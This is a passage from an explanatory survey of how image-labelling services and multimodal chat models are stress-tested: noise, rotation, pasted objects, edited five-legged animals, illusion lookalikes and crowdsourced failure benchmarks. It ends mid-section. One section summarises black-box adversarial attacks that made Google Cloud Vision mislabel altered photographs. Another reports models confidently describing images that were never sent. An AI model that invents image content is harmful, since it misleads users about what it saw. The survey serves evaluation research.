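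Results also depended on the tool. Of 576 pictures that fitted no single category, such as hybrid animals and camouflaged objects, Microsoft's tagging service returned at least one tag from the answer key for 46.4 percent, Google's tagger for 39.9 percent, and Microsoft's object detector for 8.5 percent. The detector returned nothing for more than half the pictures. The cat and giraffe results come from the detector, so a customer who used the tagger might have got better ones.

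It is also unclear how much the oddness of the pictures contributed to the failure, because Borji did not report testing the detector on ordinary cats. In an earlier test, reported in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, Goodman and Wei (2019) sent four services 100 cat pictures from ImageNet and checked whether the top label was "cat". Amazon got 99 right, Google and Clarifai 97 each, and Microsoft only 58, although Microsoft got 98 of 100 pictures of other animals right. Microsoft's service may therefore have had trouble producing the label "cat" even for ordinary pictures. The two tests used different pictures and versions, and perhaps different Microsoft products, so the difference between their results would not isolate the effect of oddness.

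D2O has no proper human baseline either. Three people saw each picture with its label and marked whether the label was correct, and they always agreed that it was. This shows that the labels fit, but a person who accepts "giraffe" as a label for an abstract sculpture might not have thought of it unprompted.

### Ordinary pictures and incomplete answer keys

Scoring is difficult even with ordinary pictures. Kubany, Ben Ishay and colleagues (2019) compared 13 commercial services and freely available models in *Comparison of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning APIs for Image Multi-Label Classification*, using 1,000 pictures from each of two public collections. They first counted a label as right only if the same word appeared in the collection's answer key. Then they also accepted near-synonyms, identified by a program that represents words as lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are.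 The table gives the share of each system's top five labels that counted as right on Visual Genome, one of the two collections.

| Service or model | Exact word | Near-synonyms accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 25% | 40% |
| IBM | 16% | 34% |
| Imagga | 16% | 35% |
| Clarifai | 12% | 27% |
| Google | 11% | 35% |
| Wolfram | 4% | 29% |
| InceptionResNet-v2, a free model trained on ImageNet | 6% | 41% |

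Changing the rule moved the free model from near the bottom to the top, and Clarifai from fourth among the commercial services to last. One picture, a street scene, helps explain the low scores under the exact rule. Its answer key has 25 entries, including "chin", "tree trunk", "man" and "guy", but not "people" or "road". Clarifai returned "city", "vehicle", "people", "road" and "street", and only "street" counted.

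Accepting near-synonyms also gave Clarifai credit for "vehicle", since the key includes "car", and brought its score to two labels out of five. InceptionResNet-v2 got the same score with "parking meter", "traffic light", "pay-phone", "mailbox" and "cash machine", though Clarifai's list is surely a better description of a street. The lenient rule also favoured the free model because ImageNet's category names often include synonyms. Each of the model's labels contained about two names on average, so it had more chances to match.

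*Peer-Ranked Precision* (2025), the nearest thing to a recent re-test of a labelling service, has the same problem. It compared Amazon Rekognition's labels with human annotations on 10,610 photographs, at a threshold of 50. On average, 14 percent of Rekognition's labels for a photograph matched a human label, and Rekognition returned 42 percent of the human labels. The paper treats the unmatched labels as false positives, but many may have been correct. Rekognition often returned 10 to 30 labels where people had supplied fewer than 10. If it returns 20 labels for a photograph with 8 human ones, at most 40 percent can match, however accurate they are. Rekognition also adds broader classes, such as "vehicle", which count as errors if the annotator wrote only "car". The paper was meant to promote a collection of human-annotated pictures, and showing that automatic labels fell short served that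 purpose.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies comparing multimodal chat models with older classifiers reach conflicting conclusions because they score answers differently. Some discard any answer that is not on the list of categories, which understates a model's accuracy, while others use multiple-choice questions with implausible wrong answers, which overstates it. Errors in the answer keys also account for much of the chat models' apparent weakness.

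### Adding noise

Another way to count failures is to start with a picture that a service labels correctly and gradually damage it. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) did this in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* by adding random specks. A digital picture stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. At a noise density of 10 percent, each number has a 10 percent chance of changing to either 0 or 255, which covers the picture in bright and dark dots.

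The researchers added impulse noise to each image, starting at a density of 5 percent and increasing it by 5 points at a time until Google Cloud Vision's labels were unrelated to the original ones. Across 100 ImageNet pictures, the average density needed was 14.25 percent, and 35 percent was enough for every picture. The service labelled a teapot "biology" at 10 percent and an airplane "bird" at 20 percent. On 40 portraits, it stopped detecting the face at an average of 23.8 percent.

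If the noise affects the three colours independently, as the paper's formula implies, a density of 14.25 percent alters about 37 percent of the pixels (1 − 0.8575³), and a density of 35 percent alters about 73 percent. The researchers wrote that people could still easily recognise the objects, and their printed examples support this. But they did not test people, so the study doesn't show how much more noise a person could tolerate than the service.

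They proposed filtering out the noise before analysing the picture. Their filter estimated the damaged values from neighbouring pixels, which usually have similar colours. Google's service had labelled one picture "gazelle" at 91 percent, but after the researchers added noise, the labels were "ecosystem", "leaf", "forest" and "flower". Filtering restored "gazelle" at 91 percent. The other filtered pictures also got mostly their original labels back, although the paper doesn't give a count. This is good evidence that the noise had caused the errors, and Google could have added such a filter without retraining its model. The filter would not help with a clay cat, which has no noise to remove.

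In 2019, Goodman and Wei tested four services by adding noise to pictures, rotating them and removing their colour. With enough noise, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai failed on nearly every cat picture, while Amazon still got about half right. Goodman and Wei guessed, but could not check, that Amazon was already cleaning up pictures before analysing them.

Goodman and Wei used random specks at densities no higher than 4 percent, but their results don't show that Google's service has become much more fragile since 2017, because the two studies scored failures too differently. Hosseini and colleagues required every label to become irrelevant, whereas Goodman and Wei counted a failure whenever the top label was no longer "cat". Taken literally, their rule would count "mammal" as a failure even if "cat" came second. Under this rule, Microsoft's service had a failure rate of 42 percent on unaltered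 images.

Noise was still a problem for some services in 2024. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested three Chinese face-recognition services, which were 98.0 to 99.8 percent accurate on clean pictures. With light noise added, Tencent's service failed to detect a face in 48.9 percent of the pictures. For a service that unlocks doors, failing to detect a face is safer than matching it to the wrong person, though it would still lock people out.

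Newer models seem to cope better with common kinds of image damage. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many kinds, presumably because their training data included plenty of damaged pictures, though noise was among the types that affected the models more. These models were different from those behind the services above, so the result does not show whether Google or Amazon fixed the weakness.

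### Turning street pictures

In *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019), Apte, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues rotated 100 street photographs in steps of 3 degrees and made about 12,000 submissions to Google Cloud Vision. These photographs avoid the ambiguity of Max Woolf's rotating rabbit-duck because a street is still a street upside down. The service returned fewer of its high-scoring labels at small angles and lost most of them at large angles.

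The researchers treated the labels for the upright picture as correct and weighted each by its confidence score. A label that disappeared after rotation added its full weight to the error, and one that returned with a lower score added part of its weight. In their worked example, the service first gave eight labels and later repeated only five of them. The error was 36 percent, nearly all of it from the loss of "number", "brand" and "black and white".

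The researchers acknowledge that the measure gives no credit for a new label, even if it means the same as a lost one. In their leading examples, the top label changed to "architecture", from "landmark" in one case and "metropolitan area" in the other. Both changes show that the service was inconsistent, but "architecture" is a good label for a picture of buildings.

The researchers also trained a separate network to estimate how far a picture had been turned, so that a program could straighten it before sending it to Google. Google's labels for the straightened pictures were mostly the original ones. But turning a picture had also added black areas around it, which the program cut off when straightening it, so some of the improvement may have come from removing those areas. A test that added the same black areas to upright pictures would have separated the two effects.

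### MetaOD: testing without an answer key

Apte and colleagues only compared the service's answers with each other, so nobody had to write down what was in each street picture. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The tester makes a change to the input that should affect the output in a known way, or not at all, and looks for outputs that don't match that expectation.

Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, automated the idea in a program called MetaOD. Its rule was that adding an object to a photograph should not change what a service detects elsewhere in it. The test had five steps:

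1. The program cut 5,843 objects out of 1,000 photographs and kept the largest tenth, since small cut-outs tended to be blurred or incomplete.
2. It sent a different photograph to the service and recorded every object the service found.
3. It chose a cut-out of the same kind as something in the photograph, such as another bird for a picture of birds, and scaled it to match.
4. It pasted the cut-out near an existing object without covering anything the service had found, and sent the new picture to the service.
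5. It ignored the answer for the pasted object and compared the rest with the first answer. If an object had vanished or a new one had appeared, the program recorded a failure.

MetaOD repeated the last two steps about ten times for each object the service had found. After a failure, it moved the pasted object towards the centre of the group and tested again, to collect more varied failures. The test used 500 photographs. The last column of the table leaves out the moved objects.

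| Service | Objects found at first | Published failures | Failures without moved objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3,750 | 6,060 of 38,939 (15.6%) | 4,621 of 37,500 (12.3%) |
| Google | 1,801 | 2,738 of 18,655 (14.7%) | 2,093 of 18,010 (11.6%) |
| Microsoft | 1,985 | 2,494 of 20,453 (12.2%) | 1,891 of 19,850 (9.5%) |
| IBM | 1,290 | 1,515 of 13,280 (11.4%) | 1,135 of 12,900 (8.8%) |

The published percentages are too high even by MetaOD's own rule. For each service, the published total equals ten pictures per detected object plus the moved-object pictures that failed. Any that passed are left out, so the failure rate for moved-object pictures is always 100 percent. The last column corrects for this.

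Amazon's service had the highest failure rate in the table, but it also detected the most objects, 7.5 per photograph compared with IBM's 2.6. Because a single change counted as a failure, a service that detected more objects had more chances to fail. Dividing the corrected failure rates by the number of objects detected gives about 1.6 failures per 100 objects for Amazon and 3.4 for IBM. This calculation is rough, but it reverses the ranking.

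Some of the recorded failures may not be defects. MetaOD treats the service's first answer as the truth, so if the service first labels a shadow as a dog and later drops the label, the correction counts as a failure. An object can also disappear because its score falls from just above the threshold to just below it, so a recorded failure can reflect only a small change in the score. Wang and Su resubmitted and inspected about 800 of the pictures that had caused failures, and found missed or invented objects but no wrong names. This check confirmed that the answers had changed, but they do not report how often the first answer was wrong.

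The edges or lighting of the pasted object could also have caused some of the failures. Wang and Su argued that the edited pictures looked natural because a statistic summarising their edges and corners overlapped by 98 to 99 percent with that of the originals. But pasting in one object leaves most of a photograph unchanged, so the overlap would be high even if the object looked badly out of place. Asking people to pick out the edited pictures would have been a better check.

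MetaOD also placed the objects where they were likely to cause failures. In a trial with 50 photographs, the researchers pasted a bird either at random or close to an existing object. Across the four services, the random positions caused failures in 12 percent of the pictures and the close ones in 19 percent. Using close positions is a sensible way to find bugs quickly, but the main test therefore does not estimate how often an extra bird in a customer's photograph would cause a failure.

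### Failures found by search

MetaOD's choice of positions was a mild form of search, and attacks that look for adversarial perturbations search much more extensively. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, ran such a search against Google Cloud Vision without access to the model's inner workings. The service labelled a photograph of skiers "dog" at 91 percent after it was altered, although the photograph still looked like skiers. This single example showed that such an error was possible but not how often it occurs.

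Later tests of the same service did report success rates. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports success on 70 percent of 50 random pictures, and *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) reports 84 percent of another 50. Both counted an attack as successful if none of the service's original top three labels remained. In one example from the 2019 test, the service labelled a picture of camera equipment "weapon" and "gun", both with scores of 94 percent, although the picture had not visibly changed.

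*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports success on 91 percent of 100 pictures that the service had first labelled correctly. This test counted any change in the top label as a success, even one from "dog" to "mammal", so the result is not clear evidence of steady progress by the attackers. *PuriDefense* (2024) again shows a successful perturbation on Google's service, with a single picture of a dog.

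A success rate of 91 percent does not mean that the service fails on 91 percent of the pictures customers are likely to send. A small colour picture, 224 pixels square, consists of 150,528 numbers, which can be changed slightly in an astronomical number of ways. Even if only one such change in a billion caused a wrong label, a good search might find one for nearly every picture, while ordinary blemishes would almost never produce one. The tests on Google Cloud Vision fit this explanation. Random noise had to be plainly visible before the service stopped labelling the picture correctly, whereas the changes found by search could be too small to see.

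A service that resists every search may still call a clay cat a "mammal", miss a painted face or have no label for a rare coin, because none of these errors depends on a carefully chosen change to the pixels. A good score on odd photographs also does not show that a service can withstand a search, since the photographs include only what the tester happened to collect. A service that handles one kind of natural difficulty well may handle another badly. Among the face-recognition models that Kang and colleagues tested, accuracy on clean pictures did not predict accuracy on noisy or otherwise damaged ones, but it did help predict accuracy on faces that differed in age, expression or pose.

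Which number matters depends on who sends the pictures. Some users of a website that blocks nudity want to get past the filter, and a single method that works can spread among them, so its operators need to know the worst case. A museum labelling its own photographs has no such opponents and would learn more from testing a random sample of those photographs.

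## Edited and missing pictures: controlled experiments on multimodal chat models

If a chat model answers that a five-legged dog has four legs, it may have miscounted, misunderstood the question or given the usual number for dogs. A paired design helps separate these explanations. Researchers ask the same question about an ordinary picture of a dog and a counterfactual image, which is a copy edited to add a fifth leg.

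A model that answers "four" for the original picture doesn't refuse the question and probably interprets it correctly. If it also answers "four" for the edited picture, the extra leg is the likely cause of the error. The pair doesn't show that the model can count legs, because a model could answer "four" for an ordinary dog without using the legs in the picture. Researchers therefore also record which wrong answers a model gives. A model that counts badly should sometimes answer "three" or "six", while one that relies on what it has learned about dogs should nearly always answer "four".

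### Five-legged animals and four-striped shoes

Vo, Dang and colleagues used this design with seven kinds of subject in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025). They used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals and to alter logos on shoes and cars, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They used ordinary programs to draw flags with one star or stripe too many or too few, chess positions with a piece missing or replaced, game boards with an extra or missing row or column, altered optical illusions, and grids in which one cell broke the pattern.

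Five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) answered every question correctly on a sample of unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, they correctly answered 25.11 percent of yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" and 17.05 percent of counting questions. They gave the familiar number in 75.70 percent of their answers to the counting questions.

The counting result is better evidence than the yes-or-no result. The right answer to the yes-or-no question was "yes" for every original and "no" for every altered picture, so a model biased toward answering "yes" would show a similar drop even if its answers didn't depend on what dogs usually look like. The table breaks down the counting result and adds GPT-5, which the researchers tested later.

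| Subject | Five models, correct | Five models, familiar answer | GPT-5, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2% | 94% | 5% |
| Logos | 6% | 93% | 15% |
| Flags | 9% | 89% | 26% |
| Chess pieces | 26% | 68% | 85% |
| Game boards | 2% | 93% | 18% |
| Optical illusions | 51% | 49% | 48% |
| Patterned grids | 22% | 43% | 18% |

The illusions do not really belong in the average, because their questions had only two possible answers and their score includes unaltered illusions. Without them, the five models' average falls from 17 percent to about 11 percent.

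The errors were too consistent to be explained by chance. When the researchers asked o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 the same questions five times, the models gave their most frequent answer 93 percent of the time, and at least one of the five answers was right for only 27 percent of the questions. Tripling the width and height of the pictures raised the average score only slightly, from 15 to 18 percent.

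The grids are a useful exception because the researchers invented them, so the models could not have memorised the right number of marks for a cell. Even so, 43 percent of the answers matched the pattern of the neighbouring cells. The models therefore based some of their answers on the rest of the picture.

The researchers also removed the background, or the equivalent surroundings in a drawn picture, and asked the counting questions again. Accuracy rose by 21 points to 38 percent, and the share of familiar answers fell from 76 to 35 percent. This is good evidence that the surroundings had encouraged the familiar answer. But the share of other wrong answers rose from about 7 to 27 percent, so other mistakes replaced roughly half of the lost familiar answers. The models had trouble counting, in addition to their tendency to give the usual number.

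### CounterCount and its human baseline

A Go board has 19 lines in each direction, and a model could easily miscount them even if it weren't relying on memory of the usual number. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by keeping most of the counts small. Its 554 pairs cover 379 subjects and include a rabbit with four ears and a car with six wheels. For each picture, people and models chose from four numbers: the true count, the usual count and two others.

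People scored 98.9 percent on the ordinary pictures and 97.5 percent on the altered ones. The average for 16 models fell from 91.6 to 49.5 percent. The models chose the familiar count in 77 percent of their errors on altered pictures, compared with about 33 percent if they had picked a wrong option at random.

The human scores somewhat overstate individual accuracy, because 25 people answered each question and the researchers scored the majority answer. If each person independently had a 70 percent chance of being right, a majority of the 25 would be right about 98 percent of the time. The scores still show that the pictures are clear. Vo and colleagues scored people individually, and those who saw each altered animal picture for two seconds were right 94 percent of the time.

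Fourteen of the 16 models came from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families and were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, both from 2026. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9 percent, but scored only 47.5 percent on altered ones, well behind Gemma 4 31B at 64.6 percent. A customer who compared the models only on ordinary pictures would have ranked them in the wrong order for altered ones. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning, so these scores may understate how well the same models perform with it on.

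Missing parts misled the models more often than extra ones. The models gave the familiar count about 65 percent of the time when the researchers removed something, such as one of four legs, and between 22 and 36 percent of the time when they added something. This makes sense because an extra tail gives a model something to detect and a missing leg does not.

### Whether the model has the right count

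A chat model could fail on the five-legged dog because its vision encoder loses the fifth leg, or because the model answers "four" even though the encoder captured all five. Fixing the first fault would require a better encoder, while fixing the second would require the model to make better use of the information the encoder already provides.

Vo and colleagues examined LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. They trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using only the output of the model's image encoder. The classifier was right on 95 percent of new pictures, while the complete model was right on 50 percent and answered "four" for 99 percent of the five-legged animals. These results suggest that the encoder's output contained the information but the rest of the model did not use it.

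But the classifier may have had an easier task than counting. An image generator had added the fifth legs in an extra editing step, which could have left traces that the classifier learned to detect. The full model also got only 66 percent right when telling four plain rectangles from five. Rectangles have no usual number, so part of the model's failure was poor counting.

Alzahrani and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it produces an answer. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the counted parts 35 percent more attention when it was right than when it was wrong, and Gemma-3-4B gave them 20 percent more. When the researchers increased the models' attention to those parts, accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of 3.3 points across the 14 open-weight models.

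The researchers conclude that the models partly encode the right count but underuse it. The direction of the effect fits this conclusion, but its size is small compared with the 42-point drop between ordinary and altered pictures. It may also be an overestimate, because the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best. They also used boxes drawn by people to decide where to increase attention, so the model had help finding the relevant part of the picture.

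*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on counting, colour, shape, direction and position. Before each question, the model received up to 32 other pictures with the correct answers, such as a five-legged dog labelled "5". With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones.

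The researchers argue that if the examples had only taught the model how to format its answers, accuracy would have improved equally on both kinds of picture. The model's near-perfect score on ordinary pictures weakens this argument, because it left little room for improvement. But the model could not have worked out the next animal's number of legs from the examples, which covered the possible answers about equally. It had to get the number from the new picture. The large model's competence was therefore greater than its initial performance suggested.

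On the counting task, the examples raised the same model's score by 29 points on altered pictures but lowered it by 6 on ordinary ones, perhaps because they made the model more likely to treat any picture as odd. Smaller models gained much less. The version of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), rather than 235 billion, got worse at judging the direction of objects in altered pictures. The researchers conclude that examples can bring out an ability the model has but do little where the ability is weak or absent.

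### Pictures that only resemble illusions

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. A chat model that calls them equal may have compared the lines, or it may have recognised a famous figure and repeated the textbook explanation. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) tested for this by drawing arrows whose shafts really were of very different lengths. People can easily see the difference, but a model that relies on the textbook explanation will say that the lines are equal.

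Ullman made a lookalike of this kind for each of ten illusions. The lookalike for the rabbit-duck drawing, for example, was an ordinary duck. Eight models answered questions about the illusions, the lookalikes and a set of simplified control pictures. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini handled the real illusions best, but they also treated most of the lookalikes as illusions. When Ullman added the words "In the following visual illusion" to the question, these three models treated nearly all of the lookalikes as illusions.

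The added words were false, so some of those errors may come from accepting the user's description rather than from misreading the picture. This can't explain the errors the models made without the added words. The three models also described some of the controls as illusions, although these were simple pictures meant only to check that the models could answer the question. The study has only ten pictures of each kind, enough to show that the error occurs but too few to rank the models. Ullman assumed that people would get every picture right but did not test this.

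An average can hide this kind of error. Vo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 classic illusions and altered versions that reversed the right answer. It scored 92 percent on the classics and 5 percent on the altered versions. The model was giving the textbook answer to nearly everything, but its average of 49 percent looks like guessing.

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, applied the same idea on a much larger scale to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. The study used 300 new drawings covering 25 illusions. Each illusion had a normal version, a reversed version and a control without the parts that cause the effect. Watanabe asked the models about every drawing in several ways and collected 460,800 answers in October 2026.

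The wording of the question greatly affected the results. When asked which line was actually longer, or an equivalent question about physical fact, Sonnet gave the illusion answer less than 1 percent of the time. Haiku did so 3 percent of the time with reasoning and 13 percent without. When told the truth and then asked which line looked longer, the models gave the illusion answer 71 to 89 percent of the time. A person would also say that one line looks longer, so this answer is not a mistake. Ullman's question, "Which is longer, the blue line or the red line?", could refer to either actual or apparent length.

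Watanabe's reversed drawings show that the newer models were not simply repeating one answer for each famous figure. When Sonnet with reasoning named a side, it chose the one the illusion favours 85 percent of the time, even though reversing the drawing changed which side that was. Watanabe notes that the data can't rule out that the model learned from text how people describe such drawings.

For some figures, the models still reported the illusion after it had been edited out. The Kanizsa figure consists of notched discs arranged so that people see a triangle that isn't there. Watanabe turned the notches outward, which removes the triangle, but the models still reported one in at least 90 percent of their answers. The same error occurred with four other figures, though for one of them only Haiku made it. Without the edited versions, a tester would have counted the models' answers about the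 original figures as evidence that they experience the illusion as people do.

### Questions with no picture at all

The most drastic control is to leave the picture out. For *Mirage*, a Stanford University study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions such as "What is the license plate number shown?" and sent them to models without any image. The right response is to point out that there is no picture, but models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described one more than 60 percent of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

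The researchers call this behaviour a mirage. If a trick image fails to upload and the tester doesn't notice, the model's answer will look like a failure of recognition. A mirage could also explain why a chat model described a tabby cat when the GDELT Project asked about a picture from Russian television.

The rate depended heavily on the prompt. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised it to between 90 and 100 percent for most models. The models noticed the missing picture more often in chat apps than when a program called them directly. But adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt removed most of that advantage. This false statement gave the models some evidence of a picture.

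Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard tests of visual understanding with all the pictures and videos removed. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their normal scores. This figure overstates what they could do without pictures, because it includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, for example, GPT-5.1 got 76 percent right with pictures and 48 percent without, so it kept 63 percent of its score. Guessing among the four options on each question would give 25 percent. GPT-5.1 scored 51 points above that level with pictures and 23 points above it without, so it kept about 45 percent of its advantage over guessing.

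For the study's best-known result, the researchers took a small language model that can't process pictures and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from a large chest X-ray test. On new questions from the same test, it outscored all the leading chat models and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, cited this as a sign that something is "deeply wrong". He concluded that jobs requiring visual understanding, such as architect or film editor, are probably safe until someone develops entirely new techniques.

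The X-ray result reveals a serious flaw in the test, since its questions evidently give away many of the answers. It is much weaker evidence about the leading chat models, because the winning model was a different one that had never processed a picture. Asadi and colleagues explicitly do not claim that models never use images, and their data show that models do. They removed every MMMU-Pro question that any of three leading models had answered correctly without its picture, which left 428 of 1,730. With the pictures restored, the three models got 67 to 73 percent of these right. After the same procedure on a test of microscope images, the models scored only 15 to 23 percent on the remaining questions, about the level of guessing among five options. The benefit of having the picture therefore varies widely by subject.

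A mirage is harder to detect when there is a picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that whether the model used the image can't be determined from the output alone, so it compares answers to the same question with and without the image. A tester can easily do the same. If a model names the coin in a photograph and gives the same name without the photograph, the first answer is weak evidence that it recognized the coin.

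Developers can also train models to decline to answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that models based on ten different systems at first gave unsupported answers to 45 to 88 percent of questions with a blank or wrong image. Training lowered the range to 3 to 18 percent. The models no longer described blank images, but they sometimes refused to answer questions about valid ones. A high mirage rate is therefore partly a result of how developers trained a model to respond, not a fixed limit on its vision.

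### Expectation, prompts and tools

People rely on expectation too. In the test by Vo and colleagues, people who saw an animal with an extra leg for only 0.2 seconds were right half the time, and a third of their answers were the usual number of legs, the same error the models made. With more time to count, they were right 70 percent of the time at half a second and 94 percent at two seconds. Unlike the models, they chose their answers from a list of numbers.

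If the models also erred because they answered too quickly, a warning or more time to reason should help. The table compares several attempts to improve scores on altered pictures. The rows come from different tests, so only the size of each change is comparable.

| Change | Models | Effect on accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use only what is visible | Five, early 2025 | 17.1% to 18.9% | Vo and colleagues |
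| Asking it to double-check | Five, early 2025 | 17.1% to 19.8% | Vo and colleagues |
| Warning that counts may be unrealistic | 16, up to 2026 | 49.5% to 53.8% | Alzahrani and colleagues |
| Blurring all but the counted parts | 16, up to 2026 | 49.5% to 53.8% | Alzahrani and colleagues |
| Switching on reasoning | Four open-weight | up 3.8 points | Alzahrani and colleagues |
| Allowing cropping and zooming | o4-mini | 23.2% to 25.1% | Vo and colleagues |
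| Giving 16 worked examples | Qwen3-VL 235B | up 27.2 points | Wang and colleagues |

Simple instructions and extra reasoning helped a little but left most of the errors. Worked examples helped much more, but not for every model. When Vo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two labelled examples, its score on the animals rose from 10 to 25 percent, and adding a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs raised it to 61 percent. With the same examples and hint, o4-mini scored only 8 percent, and some of its replies included doubts about whether the labels were correct.

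A prompt can also push a model towards the wrong answer. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) reminded the models of the familiar fact before asking about the picture. GPT-5 scored 78.3 percent on the original pictures and 46.7 percent on the altered versions, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70.7 to 46.6 percent. Because of the reminder, these scores measure how well the models resist a misleading cue, and they may be lower than an ordinary user would get.

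Sun and colleagues also gave the models close-ups of the altered part. Crops and enlarged panels improved the scores of GPT-5 and Sonnet 4, but barely changed or lowered those of several open-weight models. Whether zooming helps thus depends on the model as well as on the size of the detail. A model that can zoom also may not do so. In the test by Vo and colleagues, o4-mini used its tools on only 30 percent of the questions. It got 52 percent of those right, but they may have been easier, because the model itself selected when to use the tools. On the questions about animals, it was right only 8 percent of the time even when it used them.

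There is good evidence that when a subject is familiar, a model often gives the familiar answer even though the picture contradicts it, much more often than a person with two seconds to look. The broader claim that models recall instead of looking goes too far. Someone who reports such a failure should try a close-up and a few worked examples before concluding that the model can't recognise the detail.

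Changing how a model counts can have a larger effect than any of these prompts. Moondream-2B, a very small model, has a counting function that marks the position of each item it finds. Vo and colleagues used the number of marks as its answer, so the model had no opportunity to substitute a remembered number. Moondream-2B was right for 74 percent of the animals with an extra leg, compared with 2 percent for the five much larger chat models. But it got only 2 percent of the game boards right and none of the patterned grids.

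## Test collections built from pictures that models got wrong

Each experiment with edited pictures tests a weakness that the researchers had already identified. To find weaknesses nobody has thought of, researchers can ask many people to look for pictures that models get wrong, keep the ones that fool a model, and test a range of models on the collection. The collection then serves as a benchmark, but it has the same bias as the informal tests, since each picture was included because a model failed on it.

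### Paying people to find errors

In an early system of this kind, *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid online workers to find web pages that a hate-speech detector had missed. Random checks would have been very slow because fewer than one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and a detector that is right 95 percent of the time misses one in 20 of those. Someone checking at random would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one miss, and would come across about 1,000 false alarms on the way.

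Workers earned a cent for taking part and up to 50 cents for each page that the detector got wrong. In an early version, they mostly submitted harmless pages that the detector had flagged, because these were easier to find. Some also insisted that the detector was wrong when it was right. The researchers then set a separate task for each kind of error and paid more when the detector was more confident in its wrong answer.

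Under these rules, the detector had misclassified 27 percent of the pages that workers submitted. A second detector, which looked for adult content, had misclassified 25 percent. For comparison, the researchers had people check random samples spread evenly across the detectors' confidence scores, and these people found errors on 9 and 16 percent of pages, respectively. None of these figures measures a detector's ordinary error rate, because even the comparison samples contained far more doubtful pages than normal traffic does. The errors that workers found were also more serious. In a quarter of them, the detector was 100 percent confident in its wrong answer, so checking only low-confidence answers would have missed them.

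Google researchers applied the idea to pictures in CATS4ML, a public competition that ran in early 2021. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) explains that they wanted photographs that models would get wrong with confidence, without adversarial perturbations. Entrants searched Open Images, a collection of about nine million pictures, for ones they expected models to misjudge on a label such as "bird", "lipstick" or "muffin". They scored points when human raters disagreed with the models.

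*Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023) reports how raters and six Google models judged 10,668 different pairs of picture and label submitted by ten entrants. For 38.5 percent of the pairs, fewer than two thirds of the raters agreed on whether the label was right. The other 6,564 pairs counted as clear, and of these, 27.2 percent fooled none of the models and 10.8 percent fooled all six. Only about 45 percent of all submissions were therefore clear to people and fooled at least one model, although the entrants were trying to find such pictures.

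The raters' verdicts also depended on what they were asked. One group judged whether a label applied to a picture. A second group was told what a machine had answered and judged whether the machine was right. The two groups disagreed on 35.8 percent of the picture-label pairs that both judged, usually because one of them chose "ambiguous". A tester who shows friends a chat model's answer and asks whether it is wrong may therefore get a different human baseline from one who asks what the picture shows.

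The second group also chose reasons for the errors. Among pairs that fooled all six models, the most common reason was that the object had a similar shape to the one named. At least a quarter of the raters chose this reason in 55 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for an unusual depiction and 30 percent for reliance on the background. The muffin pictures fit this pattern, as raters agreed that 428 of the 539 submitted for "muffin" did not show one. But these reasons are opinions, since nobody changed a background to see whether the answer changed. All six models were variants of one Google design, so an error they shared may be peculiar to that design. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* (Paritosh, 2021) describes a benchmark made from the submissions.

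### Blind-Spots-Bench

Around October 2025, students on a graduate AI course at EPFL, a university in Switzerland, each proposed five questions that seemed easy for people but that leading chatbots had got wrong. The assignment resembled the one at the University of Pittsburgh, but these failures became a benchmark. Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Blind-Spots-Bench* how they cut about 287 questions to 235 by removing duplicates, questions that were too hard for people and questions that models solved easily. They then wrote down what a correct answer to each remaining question must contain.

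Only 43 of the 235 questions supply a picture and ask for an answer in words. The others use text alone or ask the model to produce a picture. Some of the 43 don't test recognition. One asks for the marked words in a word-search puzzle, and another asks for the shortest route through a diagram of arrows. The table gives some scores on the 43 questions, with the standard error of each average.

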